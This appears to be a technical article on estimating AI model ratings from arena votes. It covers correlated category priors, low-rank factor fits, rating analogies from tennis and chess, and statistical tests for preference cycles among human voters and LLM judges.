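| 0.8 | 90 | 90 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 47 | 93 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 21 | 94 | 34% |

Predictions are almost equally accurate whether the assumed correlation between skills in different categories is 0.6 or 0.95. But at 0.95, the published intervals are about half as wide as they should be, and a third of them miss the true rating. Setting the correlation somewhat too low is safer, because it makes the intervals too wide and reduces accuracy only a little.

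The choice of models in the sample can easily inflate correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.68 for pairs from different fields and 0.79 for pairs from the same field. It warns that correlations tend to be higher when the benchmarks cover models with a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. That correlation is real, but it mostly reflects progress over time, so it is of little help to someone choosing between two current models.

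In the general-skill formula, suppose adding older models doubles the standard deviation of general skill from 134 to 268 points and leaves the category deviations at 67. The correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.94, but the floor on the mathematics standard deviation also rises slightly, from 90 to 93 points, because the total spread is now 277. If the operator combines the new correlation with the old spread of 150, the formula gives a floor of 51 points. This understates the uncertainty, because the models are as specialised as before. An operator should estimate the spread and the correlation from the same set of models, preferably ones that users might still choose between.

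Overlapping categories and voters' preference for certain formatting can also inflate the correlation. An operator who only wants to predict votes can keep the formatting effect, but should still count each vote only once, even if it belongs to several categories.

### Why specialists move towards the average

The prior describes how coding and mathematics skills are related in a typical model, so it is least accurate for unusual ones. For example, a model trained heavily on software might have a true rating of 1,700 in coding but only 1,500 in mathematics. With unlimited coding votes, no mathematics votes and a correlation of 0.8, its estimated mathematics rating would be 160 points too high, at 1,660 with a standard deviation of 90.

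Direct votes gradually correct this. If the model wins half its mathematics votes against opponents rated 1,500, its rating falls to 1,569 after 20 votes and 1,521 after 100. If the operator had assumed a correlation of 0.99, the rating would have started at 1,698 and would still be 1,647 after 100 votes. A mathematics specialist with weak coding is instead rated too low in mathematics, which matters more to a reader who wants a separate mathematics ranking to find such models.

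Separate ratings for each category avoid this bias but are much noisier. When the prior is right, pooling reduces the average error across all models, though it increases the error for some specialists. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes the same case for hierarchical models in language model evaluations, particularly when some groups have far fewer observations than others.

An operator that knows which models developers built for code can soften this trade-off by giving those models their own average mathematics rating in the prior. It can also replace the normal distribution of category deviations with one that gives large deviations more probability, so that fewer direct votes can overturn the prediction. Publishing the rating from direct votes alone next to the pooled rating would let readers see how much of a model's position comes from other categories.

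### Tennis surfaces and chess time controls

Rating tennis players by surface is much like rating models by category in an arena. Professional men play on clay, grass, outdoor hard courts and indoor hard courts, and some are far better on one surface than another, but the grass season is short, so there are few matches on grass. In *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling*, Ingram (2019) fitted linked ratings for the four surfaces and chose the correlations by marginal likelihood. The correlations ranged from 0.72, between grass and indoor hard courts, to 0.81, between clay and outdoor hard courts.

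The 2018 season had 324 matches on grass and 1,072 on outdoor hard courts. If each surface's ratings had relied only on its own matches, in those proportions, the standard deviations on grass would have been about 1.8 times as large as those on outdoor hard courts. Among the top eight players on each surface, they were only about 1.2 times as large. Specialists were still visible in the ratings. At the end of 2018, Rafael Nadal was 145 points ahead of the next player on clay but one point behind Roger Federer on indoor hard courts. Dominic Thiem was sixth on clay and outside the top eight on the other surfaces.

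Adding surfaces had a modest effect on predictions. Over the 2,623 matches of 2018, it reduced the average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, from 0.634 to 0.631, while the share of winners predicted correctly fell from 63.7% to 63.6%. The search for the best correlations had not converged after 200 attempts, so better values may exist.

Ingram's later system did considerably better. On the 2018 and 2019 seasons it predicted 65.8% of matches correctly, against 63.7% for Elo and 63.5% for Glicko, and its average log loss was 0.615, against 0.632 and 0.633. But it also used the margin of victory and gave players separate adjustments for Grand Slam tournaments, so correlated surfaces can't explain all of the improvement. Judging by the smaller gain in the 2019 paper, they may explain only a minor part of it.

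Chess has separate ratings for slow (classical), rapid and blitz games. Universal Rating System's *Welcome to the URS* (2017) describes a single rating fitted to all three, with faster games given less weight because their results are less predictable. Each player also has a rapid gap and a blitz gap, which measure how much worse they play with less time. These gaps serve much the same purpose as category deviations.

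The system's designers compared it with the separate rating lists kept by FIDE, the international chess federation, on decisive games from 2013 to 2016. Their system picked the winner more often at every speed, and the improvement was larger in rapid and blitz. They had tuned about ten parameters on games up to 2015, and the system was still more accurate in 2016. But it fits several years of games at once, while FIDE updates ratings with Elo, so some of the improvement would probably have appeared even without combining the speeds.

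The US Chess Federation uses a simpler link, which *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) describes. A player new to one type of game gets a starting rating based on their ratings in the others. Each of the other ratings counts as at most five or ten games, and together they count as no more than ten. In the rulebook's example, a player rated 1,759, 1,643 and 1,658 in three systems starts a fourth at 1,702. After that, the other three ratings no longer affect the fourth. An arena could copy this rule without storing any covariances, using the formula for n_max to set the cap.

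Video games show both the appeal and the danger of using a player's skill in one mode to estimate their skill in another. *TrueSkill 2* (2018), Microsoft's successor to TrueSkill, uses skill in other game modes along with kills, experience and other information. It predicted 68% of past Halo 5 match results, against 52% for the original, though Microsoft doesn't attribute the gain to any one addition. In Halo Infinite, a later game in the series, fans discovered that playing casual modes could badly disrupt their ranked matches, according to PC Gamer's *Halo Infinite players figure out how to see personal MMR*. People may play differently when little is at stake, and a rating system that treats their casual results as good evidence of ranked skill will then match them with the wrong opponents.

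## How much evidence transfers in real arena votes

Two studies published in 2026 by Jiachun Li, David Simchi-Levi and Will Wei Sun provide the most direct evidence on how much votes in one category help rate models in another. Both use the selection from the 140k dataset described earlier, with 30 models, ten categories and each vote in only one category. Both compare separate Bradley-Terry fits for each category with a low-rank fit, which builds every rating from a few shared factors. When votes were scarce, sharing votes across categories improved the ratings about as much as collecting 50% to 100% more votes would have. The results for larger samples are harder to interpret because of how the studies measured error.

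### Fitting three shared factors

The low-rank fit gives each AI model three coordinates, u, and each category three weights, a. Model i's rating in category c is

$$\theta_{ic} = u_{i1}a_{c1} + u_{i2}a_{c2} + u_{i3}a_{c3}$$

A two-factor example shows how votes in some categories inform ratings in others. Suppose coding has weights 1 and 0.6, mathematics 1 and 0.2, and creative writing 0.8 and −0.7. A model with coordinates 80 and 30 is then 98 points above average in coding, 86 in mathematics and 43 in creative writing. Votes in coding and creative writing are enough to work out both coordinates, which then give the mathematics rating.

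With three factors, the table of ratings has 108 free parameters, compared with 290 for separate fits. The average model's three coordinates are estimated from about 5,400 votes across all categories, while a separate fit estimates each rating from an average of 541 votes.

Coordinates and weights multiply each other, which makes them hard to estimate together. But once either set is known, finding the other is ordinary logistic regression. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li and colleagues use this in four steps:

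1. Divide the votes at random into three parts. Fit the whole table of ratings to the first part, with a penalty that favours tables built from few factors. Keep the category weights of the three strongest factors.
2. Hold those weights fixed and use the second part to fit each model's three coordinates, from its votes in every category. The opponents' ratings come from step 1, so a model gets credit for facing strong opponents.
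3. Shift the coordinates so that the average model has a rating of zero in every category.
4. Hold the coordinates fixed and use the third part to refit each category's weights, from votes in that category alone. Multiply coordinates by weights to get the final table.

In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li and colleagues start from a rough estimate and alternate between the two kinds of regression, and three rounds were enough. After each round they reduce the table to three factors and clip extreme ratings. At the end they refit each side once more.

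Both studies then correct the result using votes held out of the fit. They divide the votes into groups, fit the table to all but one group, and predict the votes in the remaining group. If A beats B more often than predicted, the correction raises A's estimated lead. Votes in other categories also count, with weights that depend on the factors. The correction removes much of the error in estimating the factors, but it assumes that three factors are enough, so it can't recover a skill that they leave out.

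### Precision with 2% to 20% of the votes

In the tensor completion study, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew a random 20% of the votes and estimated four quantities from each draw. The table shows how much the estimates varied between draws, with ratings converted to Elo points.

| Quantity | SD, separate fits | SD, low-rank fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics rating, relative to the average model | 35 | 26 | 1.32 |
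| Its lead over Claude Opus 4 in mathematics | 43 | 35 | 1.22 |
| Its lead over o3 in technical coding | 24 | 20 | 1.21 |
| Its chance of beating Claude Opus 4 in mathematics | 5.5 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points | 1.17 |

Separate fits gave a standard deviation 1.24 times as large as the low-rank fit did, averaged over the four quantities. The study repeated the comparison with smaller samples. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so the square of each ratio is how many times as many votes a separate fit would need to match the low-rank fit.

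| Share of votes | Average votes per model in a category | Ratio of standard deviations | Equivalent multiple of votes | Coverage of low-rank 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 108 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 95.4% |
| 10% | 54 | 1.47 | 2.2 | 95.2% |
| 5% | 27 | 1.50 | 2.3 | 93.2% |
| 2% | 11 | 5.50 | 30 | 91.5% |

The last row greatly exaggerates the benefit of sharing votes. With about 11 votes per model, some models win or lose nearly all of them, and a separate fit without a prior gives those models extreme ratings. Going from 5% of the votes to 2% should raise the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.6, but for the separate fits it rose by a factor of 5.9. Had it risen by only 1.6, the ratio in the last row would have been about 1.5, in line with the two rows above. An ordinary prior on the separate ratings would probably have brought the ratio most of the way down to that level.

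The same weakness appears in the study's simulation, which had 200 models and 200 categories. The separate fits had an error four times as large as the ratings, so rating every model as average would have been far more accurate. The low-rank fit's error was 0.41 times as large as the ratings. Its advantage over the separate fits shows only that some constraint on the ratings is needed when votes are scarce.

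Standard deviations also leave out the bias caused by restricting the table to three factors. For Gemini's mathematics rating, the low-rank intervals would have contained the reference value about 96.5% of the time if the estimates had been unbiased, but they contained it 93.0% of the time. A bias of about 16 Elo points would explain the shortfall, and it would reduce the improvement in total error for this rating from 1.32-fold to about 1.13-fold.

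The precision of a low-rank fit also depends on how it weights the votes. Li and colleagues tried a second version of the correction, which gives extra weight to uneven matchups and to pairs of models that rarely meet. Its theory is simpler, but its standard deviation for Gemini's mathematics rating was 62 points, worse than the 35 from separate fits. The extra weight on a few unusual votes reduced precision more than the shared factors improved it.

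In a 20% sample, models have an average of 88 mathematics votes each, and a 1.32-fold gain is equivalent to about 65 more. At a skill correlation of 0.8, the limit on transfer derived earlier allows a gain this large only if ratings within a category have a standard deviation of about 80 points or less, which is plausible for 30 leading models.

### Finding the top models in each category

*Low Rank for Rank* tests rankings instead of ratings. Li and colleagues used each method to pick the five best models in every category and measured the share of picks that were wrong. Choosing at random would give an error of 0.83.

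| Share of votes | Top-five error, low-rank | Top-five error, separate | Top-ten error, low-rank | Top-ten error, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.577 | 0.654 | 0.411 | 0.477 |
| 5% | 0.463 | 0.528 | 0.311 | 0.376 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.427 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| 20% | 0.294 | 0.333 | 0.205 | 0.233 |
| 50% | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.134 |

With 10% of the votes, the low-rank fit got 1.8 of the five models wrong on average, and the separate fits got 2.1 wrong. Judging by the other rows, the separate fits would need about 16% of the votes to do as well, so using the low-rank fit has the same effect as having about 60% more votes. With 20% of the votes, the effect is the same as having about 30% more. With half the votes, the separate fits were slightly better.

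These gains are much smaller than those in the study's simulation, which had 50 models in 50 categories. With about 26 votes per model in each category, the low-rank fit cut the simulation's top-five error from 0.360 to 0.167. With 5% of the Arena votes, which is almost the same density, it cut the error only from 0.528 to 0.463. The simulated ratings came from exactly five factors, and each category's estimates could draw on votes from 49 others. An operator with ten categories of real votes should expect gains closer to the Arena result.

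Li and colleagues also examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in detail, checking in each category whether there was enough evidence from the votes to tell if it belonged in the top ten. They used its rank interval, which combines the intervals for the gaps between it and each of the 29 other models. In the table below, the first two columns of results cover all ten categories together, and the last two give the width of the rank interval in mathematics only.

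| Share of votes | Decisions settled, low-rank | Decisions settled, separate | Width in mathematics, low-rank | Width in mathematics, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 4% | 15.9 ranks | 21.6 ranks |
| 30% | 43% | 12% | 11.6 ranks | 16.3 ranks |
| 50% | 74% | 27% | 10.5 ranks | 12.1 ranks |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 7.4 ranks | 6.1 ranks |

Across the ten categories, the low-rank fit settled more decisions with half the votes than the separate fits did with all of them. In the analytical category, the low-rank fit always placed Gemini in the top ten with confidence when it used the full data, while the separate fits never did at any sample size tried.

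In mathematics, the separate fit had the narrower interval. A correct and efficient low-rank fit should never be less precise than a separate one, because it uses the same mathematics votes plus votes from other categories. The low-rank interval was probably wider because the procedure fits the table to only part of the votes at a time. Mathematics was also one of the larger categories, so there was less to gain from borrowing. Gemini had the highest mathematics rating, but even with all the votes, neither method could establish that it was the best model in that category.

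### A reference that favours separate fits

Nobody knows the models' true ratings, so Li and colleagues measured error against separate fits to the full dataset. Each sample is part of that dataset, so some of its random errors are also in the reference. If a model wins a few lucky votes in the sample, its reference rating is too high as well. This makes every method look more accurate than it is, especially separate fits, because lucky votes affect them in the same way as the reference.

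The size of this effect can be worked out. Let s be the variance of a separate estimate from all the votes, v the smaller variance of a low-rank estimate from all the votes, and f the share of votes in the sample. The true variances with a share f are s/f and v/f. If three factors really are enough, and the low-rank fit uses the votes efficiently, the errors measured against the reference have variances

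$$\text{separate: } \frac{s}{f} - s, \qquad \text{low-rank: } \frac{v}{f} + s - 2v$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the low-rank fit's measured advantage, (s − v)(1/f − 2). This is zero when f is one half, for any s and v. The table gives both advantages as multiples of s − v.

| Share of votes | True advantage of the low-rank fit | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
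| 20% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

So even if the low-rank fit were better at every sample size, the two methods would tie in this test at half the votes, and the separate fits would lead after that. The actual results were close to this. The separate fits' small lead at 50% suggests that the low-rank fit has some extra error, either from real differences that three factors miss or from splitting the votes. But an operator can't conclude from the crossover that separate fits are better once models have about 270 votes in each category. The interval widths in mathematics are firmer evidence that borrowing from other categories stops helping in large categories, because the widths don't depend on the reference.

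The reported coverage has the same problem. With all the votes, the separate fits' intervals contained Gemini's reference rank every time because the reference is the same fit to the same votes. The low-rank intervals contained it 95.8% of the time, but this measures how well two methods agree on one dataset. Testing on votes left out of both the fit and the reference would avoid this problem.

### Whether one factor would do

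Li and colleagues chose three factors because the three strongest accounted for about 95% of the squared variation in the reference ratings. This doesn't show that there are three distinct skills, because a single general skill could produce the same result. If that skill gave every pair of categories a correlation of 0.93, and everything else was specific to one category, the general factor would account for 94% of the variation. The next two components would bring the total to 95% without reflecting any shared skill.

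Neither study compares the low-rank fit with the simplest way to share votes, a single overall rating for each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is among the top three models in all ten categories, so an overall rating would probably have placed it in every top ten too, with narrower intervals than either method gave. We can't tell how much of the low-rank fit's success comes from modeling similarities between categories, such as coding being closer to mathematics than to poetry, and how much comes from modeling that some models are better at everything.

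*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* suggests that an overall rating would be hard to improve on. It fitted separate rankings to 388 groups of Arena votes, divided by language, task or both, and tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it. That test favours narrower rankings, but rankings for single tasks predicted votes only about as well as the overall ranking. Rankings for single languages seemed to do much better, but some groups had as few as 50 votes while the dataset had 52 models, so a ranking could match its own votes closely by fitting noise.

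Task rankings can still be informative when they barely improve predictions. Suppose two models are level overall, but one leads by 50 Elo points in mathematics, a gap that would move a model several places on a leaderboard. Knowing about this lead would reduce the average log loss on mathematics votes between them by only about 0.01, from 0.69.

The 5% of variation outside the three factors could also matter more than it seems to. If a typical rating is 80 points from its category's average and the missing 5% is spread evenly, each rating differs from the three-factor fit by about 18 points. Voting noise in the full dataset is about that large, so the missing part may contain no real skill. But the same 5% could also come from 80-point deviations in one rating out of 20, with the rest fitted perfectly, as would happen if a few models were specialists.

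Voters' tastes may also account for some of the general factor, since neither study uses style control. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found more than 1,000 prompts in the same dataset that were only a greeting. The answers often hardly differed, but people still chose a winner 79% of the time. Some of those choices must have been arbitrary, but any that reflected a taste for emojis or a friendlier tone would point to a preference that also affects votes on mathematics.

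### How many abilities benchmarks reveal

Benchmarks with an answer key involve no voters, so they provide a separate check on the number of factors. The factor analyses mentioned earlier mostly found one large factor, and newer results are similar. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors captured most of the variation in a public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and a comparison with random data supported up to three factors.

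*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested transfer more directly, using 16 models and 54 benchmarks for AI agents. It hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, a two-factor fit had a typical error of 0.069. Blending it with regressions between pairs of benchmarks reduced the error to 0.063, 46% below the baseline. As in the arena studies, a few factors recovered much of the missing information but left errors large enough to reorder models with similar scores.

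Some studies find a more complex structure. An older analysis, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews, found three factors, one each for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at only 0.43 and 0.51. *From Benchmarks to Skills* found its eight factors in a table of 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number of factors depends partly on which benchmarks are in the table, since a vision factor can't appear if all the benchmarks are text-only.

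It also depends on the choice of models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Removing the effect of the models' release dates lowered the share to 77% and left an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% among those released in the next six months and 64% among later models. But the three groups contain only eight, seven and four models, too few to establish a decline. If the decline is real, a correlation estimated from old votes would be too high for current models.

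Once Krakauer removed the general factor, difficult mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. This is a reason to check what a mathematics category contains before borrowing evidence from coding. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer took as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally makes the average about −0.25 even without trade-offs.

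Benchmark correlations of about 0.7 are well below the 0.93 needed to explain Li and colleagues' result with a single factor. Arena categories may be more alike than benchmarks are, because they share a chat format and voters who prefer certain styles. With a spread of 80 points and unlimited votes in nine other categories, the borrowed evidence is worth at most about 38 direct votes at a correlation of 0.7 and about 220 at 0.93. An operator should therefore estimate the correlation from arena votes instead of taking it from benchmarks.

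### Specialists and their relatives

Jung and colleagues looked for differences between topics in the same 140k dataset. They grouped the prompts by meaning into 400 clusters and then into 53 topics, such as game development, legal advice and poetry. Three Claude models outside the top 20 overall reached the top five for data analysis. A fit that relied heavily on general skill would have rated all three too low on that topic.

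With 53 topics and dozens of models, some large jumps will happen by chance. Jung and colleagues repeated the grouping with different numbers of clusters and found 86% agreement on which prompts belonged to the topics with the most unusual rankings. The result therefore doesn't depend on one way of grouping the prompts, but every grouping used the same votes and so shares the same chance variation.

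Related models provide better evidence that specialisation is real, because voting noise alone would not give them the same strong and weak topics. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) divided the 140k votes into 20 topics and looked at where each model did better or worse than its overall score predicted. Versions of the same model tended to deviate on the same topics and in the same direction. Compared with unrelated models, the correlation between deviations was 0.34 higher for versions of the same model, 0.12 higher for different sizes of one generation and 0.15 higher for other models from the same developer.

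This suggests that a new model's predecessor is another source of evidence. If the predecessor was unusually good at data analysis, an operator could start the new version slightly higher in that category and let direct votes correct it. About a third of the predecessor's deviation would be a reasonable first guess for the shift, and much less for a model of a different size. Neither low-rank study uses family relationships, though a model's relatives may influence the factors indirectly.

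Arena compared models on general and expert prompts in December 2025, focusing on whether they reason before answering. It described expert prompts as a good way to tell frontier models apart. If gaps between models are wider on expert prompts, a vote on an ordinary prompt can still help predict an expert ranking, but the operator has to scale up the gap. A low-rank fit can do this by giving the expert category larger weights. The fit would need a second factor if reasoning models gain more on expert prompts than their general ratings predict.

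### New models and later months

The arena experiments reduced the number of votes evenly across categories, so in a 10% sample, a model with few mathematics votes also had few coding votes. Operators more often face uneven data, with plenty of votes in popular categories and almost none in small ones. Borrowing should help more in that case, because the other categories have more votes to draw on, but neither study measured this. All 30 models were also among the most frequently compared in the dataset, so the studies didn't test newly released models.

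Work on benchmarks suggests caution when predicting a new model's performance from older models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* could not reliably predict the scores of a model with an unusual profile and no closely similar model in its data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full score from a few test questions and other models' results. All 11 relied on similarity between models, and they were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those used to train the methods. A new flagship model is often stronger than all earlier ones, so predictions for it may be especially unreliable.

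The votes in both low-rank studies come from little more than three months in 2025, so they can't show whether weights learned then would still work later, with different models and prompts. In April 2026, Arena released almost three years of leaderboard history covering dozens of categories. Someone could use it to check whether the correlations between categories have changed, although overlap between the categories would inflate those correlations.

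Both studies also fit all the votes at once, so they don't test how well a correlated version of Glicko would work. An operator could use the weights from a low-rank fit to set the shared part of the correlated Glicko's covariances.

No published work seems to have fitted arena votes with the general-skill model described earlier, which has a separate deviation for each category. HUMAINE used a similar structure for voters' age, ethnicity and politics. Setting the category deviations to zero would reduce the model to a single overall rating, so comparing the two versions on the same votes could show whether separate category ratings are worth having.

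## Checking for preference cycles

Every method so far gives each model one rating per category, which assumes that voters' preferences in that category are consistent enough to put the models on a single scale. A preference cycle, in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, breaks this assumption. Some cycles appear only because several categories have been pooled, and rating each category separately removes them. Others can remain within a category and distort any evidence from it that is used to rate models in related categories.

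### Why one rating can't represent a cycle

To predict all three majorities in a cycle, A's rating would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. No three numbers can do this. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the gaps to add up, so they cancel around any loop:

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B)+(\theta_B-\theta_C)+(\theta_C-\theta_A)=0$$

Suppose each model in a cycle of three wins 60% of its votes against the next. Each win rate implies a lead of 70 Elo points, so the leads add up to 211 points around the loop, but differences between ratings must add up to zero. The fitted ratings therefore can't match all three win rates, and most of the discrepancy falls on the pair with the fewest votes.

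If all three pairs have equally many votes, the three ratings come out equal. But with 1,000 votes between A and B, 1,000 between B and C, and only 100 between C and A, A's fitted rating is 53 points above B's and 105 above C's, even though C wins 60% of its votes against A. If A and B had been the rare pairing, the order would have been B, C, A. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the error bars without changing the ratings. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) describes an extreme case in which a player who always chooses rock gets a high Elo rating if enough scissors players join the tournament.

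Ratings can also mislead when there is no cycle. In an example adapted from Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), A wins 60% of its votes against both B and C, while B wins 88% against C. When every pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by total wins. With 100 votes per pair, B wins 128 of its 200 votes and A wins 120, so the fit puts B about 20 points ahead even though A beats B head to head. Xing suggests that such patterns arise when voters notice some differences between answers more easily than others. A subtle error in a fluent answer might barely affect the vote even if it matters a great deal.

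Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) constructed a worse case with five players in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but they never play each other. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time, while player 2 plays stronger opponents. Player 3's fitted rating is about 640 points higher than player 2's. After 10,000 simulated games, their confidence intervals are far apart, so a reader couldn't tell from the intervals that the order is wrong.

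### How mixing categories creates a cycle

In an example with three equally common categories, voters rank the models A > B > C in the first, B > C > A in the second, and C > A > B in the third. Neighbours in each ranking are 174 Elo points, or 1 unit of θ, apart. A Bradley-Terry model describes each category perfectly.

| Category | Order | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
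| First | A, B, C | 73.1% | 73.1% | 11.9% |
| Second | B, C, A | 11.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Third | C, A, B | 73.1% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| All votes pooled | None | 52.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Pooling the votes produces a cycle, and the overall ratings are equal. A reader would conclude that the models are interchangeable, but in every category the best model beats the worst 88% of the time. Splitting the votes by category removes the cycle.

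This cycle occurs only when the votes are split fairly evenly among the categories. If any category has more than about 38% of them, one of the three majorities flips and the cycle disappears. The example also exaggerates how much rankings differ between categories, since the correlation between any two categories is −0.5. In practice, models that are strong in one category are mostly strong in the others, so pooling the categories is more likely to distort the sizes of the gaps between models than to produce a cycle.

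Pooling votes across questions can easily produce cycles when the models are close in ability and the votes are few. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) used quality scores that ten judge models gave to answers from 63 AI systems. They compared seven systems of similar ability at a time, on five questions. On any one question, the scores put the seven answers in a consistent order, with possible ties. But when they compared each pair of systems by which one won more of the five questions, 34.7% of the seven-system comparisons contained a cycle. All of the cycles came from combining questions, and many would probably disappear with more questions.

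Combining different measures of quality can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and compared models by a vote among three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search covered many combinations of models and measures, so the result shows that such cycles exist but not that they are typical.

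A single category can combine different kinds of prompts, and a model's rank can vary between them, as Grok-4's did on two kinds of code prompt. Pooling votes from people with different tastes can also create cycles, and so can pooling votes from different months if the models or prompts changed in between. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that fitting several orderings to language models' own choices could recover consistent preferences even when the combined choices looked incoherent.

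### Testing for cycles

The most direct test compares each pair's actual votes with the fitted ratings. If A won w of its n votes against B, and the fit gives A a chance p of winning each one, the standardised error is

$$z = \frac{w-np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the sum of z² over all pairs should be close to the number of pairs minus the number of fitted gaps. For 30 models, with votes on every pair, this is 435 − 29, or 406. A much larger total means that no set of ratings fits the votes well. Standard statistical tables are unreliable when many pairs have only a few votes, as in most categories. An operator can instead simulate votes from the fitted ratings, refit the ratings to those votes, and count how often the simulated total exceeds the real one.

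A large total doesn't prove that a cycle exists, since the gaps may fail to add up without forming one. Actual cycles have to be counted, and chance produces many. If three models are equally good and each pair has an odd number of votes, their majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. Thirty equal models contain 4,060 groups of three, so chance alone would produce about 1,015 apparent cycles. Even three models spaced 50 points apart, with 15 votes per pair, appear to form a cycle about 14% of the time. The count therefore needs the same comparison with simulated votes.

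One can check three particular models for a cycle by adding up the observed leads around the loop. With n votes on each pair and closely matched models, the 95% margin on the total is about 1,180/√n points. The leads in the pooled cycle above total 57 points, and the margin shrinks to that size at about 430 votes per pair. Technical coding, the largest category in the 140k dataset, averages 44 votes per pair.

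Comparing groups of opponents uses the votes more efficiently. An operator can rate A and B from their votes against one developer's models, rate them again from their votes against all other models, and compare A's lead in the two fits. If each model has n votes against each group, and the opponents are well known and evenly matched, the margin on the change in A's lead is about 1,360/√n points. With 500 votes the margin is 61 points, so a change from +40 to −30 is probably real. With 90 votes, half the average total in general coding, the margin is 143 points, and the test would detect only very large effects.

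Failing to find a cycle in so few votes is weak evidence that none exists. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumed that the order is inconsistent unless the votes rule this out. Suppose A beats B 57–43, B beats C 57–43, and A beats C 64–36. The order would be inconsistent if A were not really better than C, or if both of the closer results were wrong. The test measures the evidence against each possibility and uses the weaker of the two. Here the weaker value is 3.9, just below the 4.23 needed at the 5% level, so these 100 votes per pair are not quite enough to confirm that the three models have a consistent order.

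With more models, every group of three has to pass, so a few nearly tied models will prevent an operator from confirming the whole leaderboard. Toyoda's test also requires the same number of votes for every pair, which arenas rarely have. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) instead develops tests of whether ratings fail to fit. These tests detect cycles much more reliably than the classical Kendall-Smith test and include versions for data in which few pairs have been compared.

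### How large the effect is in human votes

Xing ran the comparison with simulated votes on an older Arena dataset of 57,477 battles. Dropping ties and keeping only connected pairs with at least 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes, covering 32 models and 74 pairs. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic remainder. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds a full rating model on the same split.

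The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, versus an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from the fitted ratings. Only 0.8% of the simulations had a cyclic share at least as large as the observed one. After a rough correction for noise, the ratings lost about 0.0013 bits per vote. Under Xing's formula for converting misfit into lost information, this corresponds to an error of about 15 Elo points in the rating gap between a typical pair of models, or 2 percentage points in the pair's win rate.

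No single group of three stood out as a cycle, so the evidence suggests many small inconsistencies. It is also somewhat fragile. Counting ties as half-wins raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. The test also treats votes as independent, and if repeated voters or prompts increased the variance by 20%, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Xing pooled all types of prompt, so some or all of the misfit could disappear within categories. The pooled cycle in the example needs errors of 19 points per pair, about the size of the misfit Xing found.

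Tang and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of about 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 models. They fitted extra terms to half of the votes and checked whether these improved a Bradley-Terry model's fit to the other half. The first set of terms did not improve the fit. A second set, designed to capture cycles, did (p = 0.001), but this is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests because they tried it after the first set failed. Another test, which added each model's running Elo rating, overwhelmingly rejected the Bradley-Terry model, but changes over time could cause that result without any cycle.

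A leaderboard can have a clear winner even if the other models have no consistent order. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that, in early Arena votes, a majority of voters preferred GPT-4 to each other model analyzed, although the full table of win rates did not follow a single order. Someone who only wants the best model can check its record against each of the others without ranking them.

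### Cycles among model judges

Some benchmarks use a language model instead of human voters to compare two answers. Researchers can check for a cycle on a single prompt by having the model compare each pair among three answers. Arenas rarely collect such comparisons from people.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. At least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences changed on over 96% of instructions when the two answers swapped places.

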